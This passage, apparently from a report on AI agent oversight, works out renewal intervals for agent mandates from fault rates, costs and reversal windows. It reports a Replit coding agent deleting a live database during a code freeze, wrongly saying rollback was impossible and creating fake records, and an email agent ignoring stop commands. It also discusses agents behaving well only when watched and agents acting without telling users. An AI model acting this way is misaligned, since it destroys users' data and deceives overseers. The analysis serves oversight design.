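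The errors also probably lean towards low ratings, because the vendor and the manager who bought the agent both prefer them. Splitting one agent into several can lower the rating without reducing the danger, since ten agents with a £200 limit each can spend as much as one with a £2,000 limit. A principal can counter this by rating the agents together and having someone with no stake in the result assign the tier. Under the research rule, the ethics board has that role, and it sets the interval for a study that somebody else wants to run. Even a disinterested assessor tends to look at what an agent is allowed to do, such as how much it can spend, and that would have given no warning of the yoghurt fault.

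### What a clean year proves

Suppose the grocer has renewed the ordering agent every month for a year and found nothing wrong. That record is weaker evidence for moving to quarterly renewal than it looks, even if the reviews were perfect.

Let *p* be the probability that a fault occurs in any one month, and suppose that it stays the same and that the months are independent. The probability of *n* clean months in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run this clean would still happen 5% of the time:

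upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For twelve months this gives about 22%. An agent that developed a fault in 22% of months would still have a clean year about one time in twenty. The true figure may be much lower, but the record alone can't rule out 22%. The grocer would need 59 clean months, almost five years, to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

Reviewing more often doesn't strengthen this kind of record, because its strength depends on how long the agent has run without a fault. If the grocer had checked every week and found no faults in 52 weeks, the bound would be 5.6% a week, which again comes to about 22% a month.

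Reviews that miss faults weaken the record further. Suppose each fault lasts for only one renewal, so the grocer has one chance to notice it. If the grocer catches 80% of faults, the upper bound on the monthly fault probability rises to about 28%. If the grocer catches only 30%, it rises to about 74%, and a clean year is very little evidence that the agent is reliable.

Persistent faults create a different problem, because a reviewer who misses them produces clean renewals, and clean renewals lead to longer intervals. With a catch rate of 0.3, a fault that is already present has a 34% chance of getting through three renewals in a row (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With a catch rate of 0.8, the chance is below 1%. Under an earned interval, the least attentive principal therefore ends up reviewing least often. A fixed calendar avoids this because a careless renewal doesn't change the next review date.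 Before counting a renewal towards a longer interval, a principal should have some evidence that the review could have found a fault. Pan similarly thinks banks should gather evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay.

Those who favour earned intervals can make up for one grocer's short record by pooling records from many shops, which is a good answer to the small numbers. If 500 shops use the same ordering agent for a month and none finds a fault, the upper bound on the monthly fault rate falls to about 0.6%. A vendor could publish such figures. Pooling works best for faults that come from the agent itself, such as a misreading of "little waste", and less well for those that depend on one shop's suppliers or on what its owner wants. The shops also share a model, so one bad update could affect all 500 at once, in which case their records are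 not independent.

Counting actions instead of months also gives larger numbers, but the same warning applies. An agent that changes 43,200 product listings in a month might get thousands of them right. If one misread instruction would have spoiled them all, they count as only one test of whether the agent read the instruction correctly.

### When the record stops applying

If the vendor replaces the language model, the agent's old clean months become a weaker guide, because the new agent may read the same mandate differently. They are still some evidence, since the tools, suppliers and spending limits may be the same, so a principal could count them at a reduced weight. If twelve old months counted as six, for example, the upper bound would rise from 22% to 39%. The right weight is not obvious, because it depends on how similar the two models are at this particular job.

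An agent's good conduct under close review may also depend on that review, partly because the reviewer helps. A grocer who corrects a small misunderstanding every week is partly responsible for the agent's clean record, and quarterly renewal takes most of that help away. The Cadence experiment gives some support for this. Wang and colleagues judged that in 112 of the 246 tasks the two agents solved under Cadence, the agent would probably have failed without the monitor's correction. A summary of results would show only the final successes, so a principal who wants to know whether an agent can manage with less review needs to count the corrections as well.

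Another reason is that the agent may recognise the review. Bengio and colleagues' research priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can or would do. If an agent behaves well only when it expects scrutiny, each clean renewal gives it a longer period in which it expects less scrutiny. They are writing about testing, and don't report an agent exploiting a renewal schedule this way. For ordinary agents the reviewer's help is probably the more common problem, but keeping some unannounced checks after lengthening the interval addresses both.

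### A maximum and a reset

The usual reply to these objections is to cap the interval and shorten it again when circumstances change. The research rule has a one-year maximum for the studies it still subjects to continuing review, Cadence has a maximum of 20 steps, and US bank regulators cap the longer examination cycle they allow well-rated banks.

A maximum interval limits the damage when an agent is placed in the wrong tier or has a good record by luck. If no agent can go more than twelve weeks without renewal, and each renewal catches four faults in five, the average fault lasts no more than about 63 days, however generously the agent was rated. But Cadence provides almost no evidence about where to set the maximum, because the interval reached 20 steps at only 1.7% of inspections.

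In Cadence, only a bad check shortens the interval, which is reasonable for a coding task in which the agent and its instructions stay the same. A mandate that lasts for months also needs its interval reset when there is a new model, a new tool, a wider scope, a higher spending limit or a jump in the agent's pace. Bengio and colleagues similarly recommend, for an agent's identity credentials, that model developers announce material changes, such as further training or an upgrade in capability, so that the organisation using the agent can verify it again. Zhang and Zhang's scheme for detecting drift would go further, since its monitor suspends an agent's authority after any kind of change that the original grant didn't allow for. A reset brings the next renewal forward but lets the agent keep working, so suspension makes more sense where a few days of unauthorised activity could do serious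 harm.

Triggers of this kind will miss some cases. Wang and colleagues also tested LivePlan, a monitor that steps in when the agent's actions match a known pattern of trouble, such as a loop. In one experiment, 152 of the 300 tasks still failed, and in 35 of those the monitor never stepped in. The agent had typically looked for the bug in the wrong place or repaired only part of it, which matched none of the monitor's patterns. Checks at set intervals at least ensure that someone looks at such cases.

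To combine these ideas, the grocer could start the ordering agent with a four-week interval and add two weeks after each clean renewal, up to a maximum of twelve. A fault or a material change would reset the interval to four weeks and bring the next renewal forward to no more than four weeks away. Without either, renewals would fall in weeks 4, 10, 18 and 28, and the next interval would be twelve weeks. The numbers are illustrative, but the slow increase follows the one finding from Cadence that bears on how quickly to lengthen the interval.

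If the vendor updates the model every thirteen weeks, however, the agent never gets that far. It passes renewals in weeks 4 and 10, begins an eight-week interval and then goes back to four weeks when the update arrives. An agent whose vendor updates it often enough will stay near the starting interval, leaving the grocer with nearly a fixed schedule and extra paperwork. The grocer could ignore minor updates, but then someone has to decide which ones are minor, and the vendor has an incentive to classify most of them that way. A fairer test is to run the old and new versions on the same past orders and reset the interval if their decisions differ in ways that matter.

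## The case for scaling the interval to how fast consequences accumulate

Ranking agents by risk shows which ones should come up for renewal most often, but not how many weeks each tier should get between renewals. A principal who can roughly estimate the cost of a renewal and the damage from an unnoticed fault can calculate that interval. It should be shorter when the damage builds up faster.

### The square-root formula

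Suppose a furniture retailer has an agent that updates the prices on its website. A renewal costs the retailer *c* = $500 in managers' time (here *c* is a cost, not the catch rate). Faults arise at a rate of *r* = 0.02 per day, or one every 50 days on average. While a fault lasts, it costs *a* = $200 a day in refunds and underpriced sales. Assume that each renewal catches every fault present, although real renewals miss some.

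Renewing every *T* days costs *c*/*T* per day. During one interval, *rT* faults arise on average. As in the earlier formula, each waits *T*/2 days on average for the next renewal, so it costs *aT*/2. The expected harm is therefore *raT*²/2 per interval, or *raT*/2 per day, and

cost per day = *c*/*T* + *raT*/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer, and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

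*T* = √(2*c*/(*ra*)).

For the retailer, this is the square root of 1,000/4, or about 16 days. At that interval, renewals and faults each cost the retailer about $32 a day, for a total of about $63. The total would be $85 a day with weekly renewals and $77 with renewals every 30 days.

The derivation assumes faults are rare enough that each adds its own harm. If a second fault did no extra damage while the first was still running, the best interval would be nearly 18 days. That correction is small compared with the likely errors in *r* and *a*.

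If a fault costs four times as much, $800 a day, the best interval halves to about 8 days rather than falling to a quarter, because extra renewals also cost money. If the agent works ten times as fast, it may produce ten times as many faults, each doing ten times as much harm per day. Then *r* and *a* both rise tenfold, their product rises a hundredfold, and the interval falls to a tenth of its original length, about 38 hours.

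Whether *r* rises with speed depends on where the faults come from. An agent that misreads one price in every 50,000 will make ten times as many mistakes if it handles ten times as many prices. But if the faults start when a supplier rearranges its catalogue, a faster agent doesn't encounter them more often. In that case only *a* rises, and the best interval is 5 days.

The figure for *a* should include only harm that continues until someone stops it. If an agent sends $20,000 to the wrong account, the loss is complete before any renewal, so a shorter interval can't reduce it, though a spending limit or per-action approval might.

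Similarly, *c* should include only the part of a renewal's cost that stays the same whatever the interval. Suppose $300 of the $500 pays someone to read the price changes since the last renewal. Renewing twice as often halves the reading each time, so the daily cost of reading doesn't change. That makes *c* $200, and the best interval drops from 16 days to 10.

### When harm compounds

Suppose the harm starts at $200 a day and doubles every week, because other shopping sites copy the wrong prices and more customers find them. The best interval is then about 11 days, compared with 16 if the harm stays at $200 a day, and the lowest achievable cost rises from $63 to about $78 a day.

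Compounding matters much more when a principal renews late. Renewing every 30 days costs $77 a day if harm accumulates steadily, which is not far above the minimum, but about $228 a day if the harm doubles weekly.

When harm compounds, setting the interval too long is also a worse mistake than setting it too short. If harm accumulates steadily, doubling or halving the best interval raises the cost by 25%. If harm doubles every week, doubling the interval raises the cost by about 60% and halving it by about 34%. A principal who suspects that harm compounds but can't estimate the rate should therefore lean towards a shorter interval. Harm can also level off, for instance once the agent has mispriced everything in the shop, which favours a longer interval. If harm becomes permanent after a certain date, the interval needs a limit based on the reversal window.

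### From failing machines to drifting agents

This reasoning comes from factories. In 1956 Acheson Duncan published a method for designing the most economical control chart, on which a manufacturer plots sample measurements to see whether a process has gone out of adjustment. Sampling more often costs more but shortens the time a faulty process spends turning out bad parts. In 1963 Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied the related problem of when to check equipment whose failure stays hidden until someone inspects it.

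A machine that suddenly goes out of adjustment is a good analogue of a fault. AI agents can also change by degrees, and Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, adapted the formula to that case. They treat an agent's reliability as a hidden level that moves up or down by a random amount each week, with variance *q*. After an evaluation, the firm knows the level fairly well, and its uncertainty then grows week by week. If acting on a wrong estimate costs κ per unit of that uncertainty, the best interval between evaluations is

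*h* = √(2*c*/(κ*q*)).

This is the earlier formula with κ*q* in place of *ra*. It assumes a simplified cost function and holds when the error in each evaluation is small compared with the drift between evaluations. Faster drift shortens the interval, again following a square-root relationship.

Zhang and Esposito applied the model to an agent that conducts live job interviews by video for micro1, a recruitment firm. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026, in 14 roughly fortnightly batches. They marked nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, audio quality and how the agent handled interruptions.

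Zhang and Esposito estimated how long an evaluation stays informative if the firm stops evaluating and releases no new version. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability would be as large as the biggest change they had seen around a software release, so the firm would no longer be able to tell whether a change of that size had happened. They couldn't calculate the best interval because the data didn't include the cost of a batch or the loss from poor reliability.

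The 95% range for that estimate runs from 1 week to 21 weeks. Fourteen batches are very few for measuring a rate of drift, and the agent's scores moved in a few jumps, the largest in late May, seven weeks after the most recent release. When Zhang and Esposito accounted for that jump separately, the estimated drift between the remaining batches fell to zero, although a substantial rate was still consistent with the data. They couldn't tell whether the jump came from an unrecorded change at the firm, an update by the model's vendor or a different mix of candidates.

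Five weeks is therefore a poor general renewal interval. A principal can learn more from the late-May jump. It was an improvement, but a decline could have arrived the same way, and a rule that brings renewal forward only after a recorded release would have missed it. A time limit is worth keeping even when the vendor reports no changes.

Zhang and Esposito also prove that a review has no value if nothing it finds can change what happens next, so its net value is minus its cost. At micro1, findings arrived about every two weeks, but the firm changed the live agent only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito think this suggests that the bottleneck was repairs rather than information, although a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

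The formula assumes that a fault ends at the renewal that finds it. The principal can always end the mandate, but a retailer with no other way to update its prices can't realistically do so. If the vendor also fixes problems only once a quarter, renewing every 16 days mostly produces a list of faults that continue. The retailer would do better to spend the money on a fallback, so that it could realistically refuse renewal.

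### Choosing when to check during a task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues tested the same trade-off within a single task in *When Should Users Check?* (CHI 2026). They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. Most of the eight followed a similar routine when something went wrong, and the researchers built a model around it.

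Suppose the user has confirmed all the work up to some step. Each step the agent takes after that has some probability of being right, and one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. At the next check, the user spends some time checking whether the result is right. If it is, the agent continues from there. If it isn't, the user returns to the last confirmed step, inspects the later steps one by one until they find the first error, and explains the correction. The agent then redoes the work from the step with the error.

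The expected time for any proposed check is the sum of three parts. These are the time to confirm, the expected time to finish the task if the work is right, and the expected time to find the first error, correct it, redo the work and finish if it is wrong. The second part is weighted by the probability that the work is right, and the third is added up over each place the first error could be, weighted by the probability that it is there. An algorithm starts from the final step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from every starting point.

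In their example, a five-step task has success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. An agent starting at step 1 gets its first check after step 2, when it has finished the two steps most likely to fail. If the work is right, the agent runs to the end without another check. If step 2 was wrong, the agent restarts there and gets its next check after step 3.

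With these values, the model gives an expected 7.5 units of checking and repeated work. Checking after every step would take 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. These totals exclude the agent's first attempt at each step and the time the user spends explaining corrections.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person tried both schedules on all three kinds of task. Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

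Intermediate checks helped most when the agent went wrong early. They cut the time taken by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones. This agrees with the Cadence experiment on coding agents, where much of the improvement seemed to come from making the first check earlier.

The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Both runs in every comparison contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had none. In those runs, an intermediate check only adds time.

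The participants also tried only two schedules. The researchers simulated others by placing checks at random with varying frequency. Total time was high with very few or very many checks and lowest in between, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best of these. This supports a U-shaped relationship between checking frequency and total time, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the model, so it can't test them.

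The model assumes that an agent can always redo its work, so an error only loses time. That assumption matters a great deal for agents that act in the world. A retailer, for example, can't redo a week in which it mistakenly sold sofas at half price. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some errors are irreversible, and suggest that future work examine mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears.

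The experiment's checks also took seconds, within tasks of a few minutes, and tested whether the work so far was correct, whereas a renewal is a decision about whether the agent should keep its authority. The experiment supports the idea that intermediate checks can be worth the effort they take, but it doesn't show how many days should pass between renewals.

### Counting activity instead of days

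The tenfold-faster agent in the first example needed renewal ten times as often, so it did the same amount of work between renewals. A principal can therefore set the limit as an amount of work, so that the interval adjusts to the agent's pace. Suppose the retailer's agent changes 1,000 prices a day, or about 16,000 in sixteen days. If the limit is 16,000 changes and the agent speeds up to 10,000 a day, renewal comes after about a day and a half without anyone revising the interval.

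More generally, let *p* be the probability that one action starts a fault, and let *d* be the harm each later action does while the fault lasts. The best number of actions between renewals is √(2*c*/(*pd*)), which doesn't depend on speed. This formula holds only when both the faults and the harm increase with the number of actions. When the faults come from suppliers' catalogues, the faster agent's best interval is 5 days, or 50,000 changes, so a limit of 16,000 changes would require renewal about three times too often.

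The principal also has to choose what to count. Counting actions works well when they have similar consequences, as price changes do. Counting money spent is better when the main danger is wasted spending. If the grocer in the earlier example renews after every £5,000 of orders, a fault that makes the agent order too much will also bring the renewal forward. Computing time is easy to measure from outside the agent, but it may have little to do with harm, since an agent can run for an hour without changing anything or delete a database in a second.

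Any of these counts can trigger renewal too late, or never, if a fault makes the agent do less. An ordering agent that stops ordering milk spends less and reaches its spending limit later, while the shelves empty. If it stops ordering altogether, it never reaches the limit. The mandate should therefore come up for renewal at an activity limit or on a set date, whichever comes first.

Recent designs for AI agents include triggers of this kind. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes an architecture in which the program that coordinates several agents can request human review when costs accumulate or the agents' behaviour looks unusual. The design doesn't specify how much cost should trigger a review.

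In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) added a review system to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for use on research tasks. Once the agent has made 10 tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a command to run a test) or worked for 5 minutes, it must review its results before it finishes its response. The 5 minutes exclude idle time and time spent waiting for the user, and the user can change both thresholds. Carrying out a plan also triggers a review, whatever the count.

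In five test cases, the agent told the user about important problems that it had left out when it worked without the system. In one, data meant for checking a model had leaked into its training data. Sun and colleagues didn't compare the threshold of 10 calls or 5 minutes with others, so the cases don't show that it is a good one. The agent also reviews its own work, so this is not renewal by a principal, although a principal could tie renewal to the same kind of counter.

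Automated review can be very cheap, which makes the best interval under the square-root formula much shorter. If a review cost the retailer $5 instead of $500, the interval would fall from 16 days to about 38 hours. But *c* has to include the cost of the time people spend on false alarms. Sun and colleagues tested three AI models as reviewers on 50 excerpts from coding sessions that contained nothing the user needed to check. Even with the researchers' method for organising the evidence, the models raised unnecessary alerts on 16%, 30% and 84% of the excerpts.

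A count can also give some actions more weight than others. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) studied where to put a limited number of checks in a long sequence of steps, such as a production line or a chain of AI reasoning. Each step blurs the evidence about whether earlier steps were right. If every step blurs it equally, evenly spaced checks give the best worst-case result. With 50 steps and four checks, for example, no stretch between checks needs to be longer than 10 steps. If some steps blur the evidence more, checks should be closer together around those steps.

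Emadi's proofs concern how to trace a bad outcome to the step that caused it, so they don't establish the best way to limit harm. A principal could still adapt Emadi's method of measuring distance by counting how much harm each action might do instead of how much information each step loses. The retailer might count a price change as one point and a refund as 20, and renew the mandate when the total reaches 16,000.

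### When nobody knows the inputs

The weakness of all these formulas is that principals seldom know *r* or *a*. In the retailer's case, a year of operation would produce about seven faults, enough to estimate *r* to within a factor of about two and a half. An agent ten times as reliable would probably produce at most one or two in that time, too few to estimate *r* as closely.

The harm is often harder to estimate than the cost of review. Zhang and Esposito knew that micro1 paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, but they didn't know how much a single complaint from a job candidate cost the firm, so they used values from $25 to $250. If *a* is uncertain by a factor of ten, the calculated interval is uncertain by a factor of about three.

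An agent's measured quality can depend on who measures it. Two of the micro1 reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches. When the stricter one joined, the average score stayed almost flat while the agent was improving. A principal who hands renewals to a new manager could mistake a stricter reviewer for a worse agent, unless both managers review some of the same work.

Because the formula takes a square root, these errors cost less than they appear to. The table shows what the retailer would pay if it misjudged *r* × *a* and used the resulting interval.

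| Estimate of *r* × *a* | Interval | Cost per day | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 days | $63 | none |
| 4 times too low | 32 days | $79 | 25% |
| 4 times too high | 8 days | $79 | 25% |
| 16 times too low | 63 days | $134 | 113% |
| 100 times too low | 158 days | $319 | 405% |

A fourfold error in either *r* or *a* therefore adds only a quarter to the cost. If the retailer gets both wrong by a factor of four, the errors may cancel out or combine into the sixteenfold error that more than doubles the cost. The table assumes steady harm, and an interval that is too long costs considerably more when harm compounds.

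A principal who is unsure of *r* × *a* should usually renew more often than their middle guess implies, because the possibility of serious harm shortens the best interval more than the possibility of trivial harm lengthens it. Suppose the retailer thinks *r* × *a* is equally likely to be $1 or $16 a day. The geometric mean, $4, gives an interval of 16 days. But the expected cost depends on the arithmetic mean, $8.50, which gives about 11 days.

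A principal with no recorded faults can start from an upper bound on *r*. Twelve clean months can't rule out a fault rate of 22% a month, or about 0.008 a day. With the retailer's other figures, that rate gives an interval of about 25 days. If the reviews were thorough and the estimates of *c* and *a* are sound, the best interval is probably longer, and the retailer can lengthen its own as the clean record grows.

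## The case for renewing while actions can still be reversed

Under the square-root formula, a principal accepts an occasional expensive fault when preventing it would cost more. That may be unacceptable when a fault could cause permanent damage, such as the loss of every customer record. The fourth rule therefore sets the renewal interval so that whoever finds a fault still has time to undo the damage.

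### A limit on the interval

Suppose an agent maintains a firm's customer records. The firm keeps each daily backup for 30 days, and it needs 2 days to stop the agent and restore lost records after someone notices a problem. In the worst case, a fault begins just after a renewal and runs for a whole interval before the next one. The rule is therefore

interval + response time ≤ reversal window.

With these figures, the firm can leave at most 28 days between renewals, though it may have other reasons to renew more often.

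A 28-day interval is short enough only if a single renewal always finds the fault. Suppose instead that each renewal independently catches 60% of the faults present, and that the firm will accept at most a 5% chance of finding a fault too late. After one renewal 40% of faults remain, after two 16%, after three 6.4% and after four 2.6%. Four renewals have to fit into the 28 days, so the interval is 7 days.

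More generally, let *W* be the reversal window, *R* the response time, *c* the catch rate and *e* the acceptable chance of escape. If *n* is the smallest whole number for which (1 − *c*)^*n* ≤ *e*, then

longest interval = (*W* − *R*)/*n*.

At a catch rate of 80%, the firm needs only two renewals and can renew every 14 days. At 30%, it needs nine, or about one every three days. Even at 80%, the grocer's two-day interval for returnable yoghurt would shrink to one day.

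If one fault in ten never appears in the report that the principal reads, at least 10% of faults will go undetected however often the mandate comes up for renewal. The firm would do better to change the report, for instance by adding a count of customer records to compare with last month's.

A firm that misses the limit doesn't always lose everything. If the agent deletes a few records every day and the firm tries to restore them on day 37, the oldest surviving backup will date from day 7, so the firm can recover everything except the records deleted in the first week.

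The response time is easy to underestimate. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta whose email agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting until she terminated the process by hand. Repairs also require a record of what the agent did and why. Without one, someone has to work out which actions followed from the fault before undoing any of them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment, is rarer still.

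### How long different actions stay reversible

Reversal windows range from months to nothing at all.

| Action | Reversal window | Limits on reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file in Google Drive | 30 days in the trash | Someone may empty the trash sooner |
| Buying goods online as a consumer in the EU | 14 days after delivery | Goods that spoil quickly are exempt |
| Paying by direct debit in the EU | 8 weeks | The payer may still owe the money |
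| Publishing a statement | Until somebody reads it | A correction may not reach every reader |
| Disclosing a password | Until somebody copies it | A new password can't undo earlier access |

With a two-day response time and perfect renewals, the first three allow intervals of 28, 12 and 54 days. The EU's right to return goods covers only consumers, though, so a shop depends on its wholesaler's terms. EU law also gives people up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, but a bank might argue that a customer who let an agent pay had authorised the agent's mistakes.

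*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. If only the vendor can restore the backup, the firm's response time includes the time spent waiting for the vendor.

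Some actions can't be undone exactly but have an acceptable remedy. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) give as examples cancelling a booked ticket for a fee and correcting an email already sent. The principal has to decide beforehand which remedy and cost would be acceptable, because the length of the window for reversal depends on both.

When one mandate covers several kinds of action, the shortest reversal window sets the renewal interval. If the agent that maintains the customer records can also buy office supplies, a 14-day return period cuts the firm's limit from 28 days to 12. The firm could give the purchases a separate mandate or accept that it may be unable to return some of them.

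### Why a window can close early

Once other people and systems rely on what an agent has done, undoing it damages their work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a file and then restoring it from a saved copy. In all eight trials where someone had made a later edit, the restoration erased that edit too. A more selective method removed the agent's change and kept the later one when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

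The same problem occurred in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. This would have counted as a perfect recovery under a check that compared only the "before" and "after" states.

For the firm with 30 days of backups, the usable window may be much shorter, because staff add and correct records every day and restoring an old copy of the whole database would erase all changes made since. If the firm can re-enter at most a week's work, the reversal window is 7 days and the longest renewal interval is 5 days. With a catch rate of 60% and the same 5% tolerance, it would have to renew every 30 hours. Restoring only the damaged records would keep more of the 30 days usable.

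The agent's own later actions can also narrow the options. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits which corrections remain possible. If the agent wrongly closes an account and then emails the customer about it, the firm can reopen the account, but the customer may already have gone to a competitor.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Huang places the deletion on the ninth day of the project, although Gizmodo gives the eighth.

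Lemkin was watching closely. According to SaaStr, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters not to make unauthorised changes. The agent could reach the live data because the development version of the app used the same database as the live version, which he hadn't realised.

The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Even so, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, refers to "permanent data loss".

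Daily renewal probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion, since eight days of mostly acceptable work gave little reason to end the mandate and the deletion was quick. Lemkin avoided a permanent loss because he noticed quickly, a recoverable copy still existed, and he tried to restore it despite what the agent had told him. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand and let the copy expire. Huang adds that the agent had created 4,000 fake user records, which could have hidden the loss from someone who checked only whether the database still had entries.

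A principal should therefore find out how to restore the data before granting the mandate, and shouldn't rely on the agent to know. The procedure can also change. Replit's later documentation says that a rollback leaves the database alone by default, removes all changes made since the chosen point, and doesn't restore the live database, which needs a separate procedure. Someone who remembered the old guide would now expect a rollback to do more than it does. According to Fortune, Replit began separating development databases from live ones after the incident, which reduces the need for recovery.

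### Actions that no interval can protect

If an agent posts a customer's medical details online, renewing its mandate an hour later won't make them private again. When an action can't be reversed in time to help, the principal has to intervene before it takes effect.

Estimates of how common irreversible actions are depend on what researchers count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million tool calls and classed 0.8% as irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's own model, judged the calls one at a time, and nearly half came from software engineering, where undoing work is relatively easy. Waghmare and Sufi counted available tools instead of calls. Of 203 tools that could change something, their draft ratings classed 115 as irreversible. An agent may have many such tools but seldom use them.

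If irreversible calls occurred at random at a rate of 0.8%, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

Per-action approval is the most direct protection, and its main drawback is interruption. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to recordings of agents doing benchmark tasks, such as customer service. The rules required approval for any action that was irreversible, hard to reverse or reversible only at some cost, and for some web requests after the agent had read data. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the rules required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per run. No person answered these requests, so the replay measures how often people would be asked, not how well they would decide. Saving a copy before each eligible file change would have avoided only one of the 1,904 approvals, because very few actions in ordinary runs were changes that a private copy could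 undo.

Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. Amazon Web Services, for example, waits 7 to 30 days before deleting an encryption key, because deletion makes the data it protects unreadable, and the customer can cancel during that time. If nobody checks the queue of delayed actions between renewals, the delay must cover the renewal interval plus the response time, so a firm that renews weekly and takes 2 days to respond needs a delay of at least 9 days. An alert for each queued action would allow a shorter delay. Zhai and colleagues similarly suggest moving irreversible steps to the end of a workflow, so that the user has more time to change their mind. Long delays are impractical for time-sensitive actions, such as buying concert tickets.

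The principal can also leave an action out of the mandate altogether, but this prevents some useful work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks actions without a good enough way to undo them. People first wrote down how to reverse each type of action and under what conditions. The gate then scores a proposed sequence of actions by its least reversible step, from 0 (irreversible) to 1, and blocks any sequence that scores below 0.8.

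Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six AI models on simulated customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, it raised the average scores of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered the scores of the two that had done best without it. On retail tasks, five of the six scored lower with the gate, one by 0.24. These scores measure whether the agent completed the task, not how much harm the gate prevented, but they suggest that a blanket ban on irreversible actions can make a capable agent much less useful.

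### Mistakes about what can be undone

The main objection to the rule is that people often misjudge reversibility, and an interval based on the wrong window gives false confidence. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft tool ratings, he agreed with only 75. He rated 67 tools less reversible than the draft had, and 6 more reversible. This was a weak test, because he helped write the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Still, much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it, and a principal has to settle the same questions.

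The same action can also be reversible in one setting and permanent in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain input box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. An agent with permission to close tabs could permanently delete a user's unsaved writing, depending on the browser and the editor.

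Believing that an action is reversible may also change what agents do. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some of its tests on 13 agents with a reversible action in place of the original one. Four agents became 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act in one version, and three became 29 to 38 points more likely in another. In a third version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. Acting more readily makes sense if someone can undo a mistake, but the principal has to know about the mistake in time.

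Better information about which actions can be reversed would help. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that previews which steps the system can restore and marks those it can't, to avoid an "illusion of complete reversibility".

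Rehearsing a recovery is more convincing than labelling an action reversible. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, caution that researchers have often tested recovery only in settings they can reset, and advise giving agents more scope only where there is evidence of safe recovery. At each renewal, the firm could restore a few records from its oldest backup to check whether the backup works and how long recovery takes. It could then correct both figures in the rule before it needed them.

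### Small steps and temporary harm

A series of reversible actions can have an irreversible result. Suppose the grocer's agent moves a little of each week's order from one wholesaler to another. The grocer could reverse any week's change by ordering differently the next week. But after three months, the first wholesaler gives the shop's delivery slot to another customer, and the grocer can't get it back. A gate that scores a sequence by its least reversible step would pass this one, because each step is reversible on its own.

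A user who approves each action separately can miss the same problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, but sending the file would disclose the rows the user wanted to keep private.

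A renewal can catch slow accumulation better than per-action approval if the principal looks at the total change since the mandate began. The grocer would need to compare each wholesaler's share of orders now with its share three months ago, because a comparison with last week would show almost nothing. The reversal window then lasts until the combined change becomes permanent, and the grocer may have to ask the wholesaler when that is. Even a daily renewal could come too late for a disclosure like the one to the auditor.

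The rule also leaves out harm that people suffer before a reversal. Huang describes an Amazon coding tool that chose to delete and recreate a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Rebuilding the environment couldn't give customers those hours back. If two agents both had 30-day backups and a two-day response time, the limit would be 28 days for each, even if one's faults cost $20 a day until somebody undid them and the other's cost $2,000 a day.

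## Whether frequent renewal makes approval reflexive

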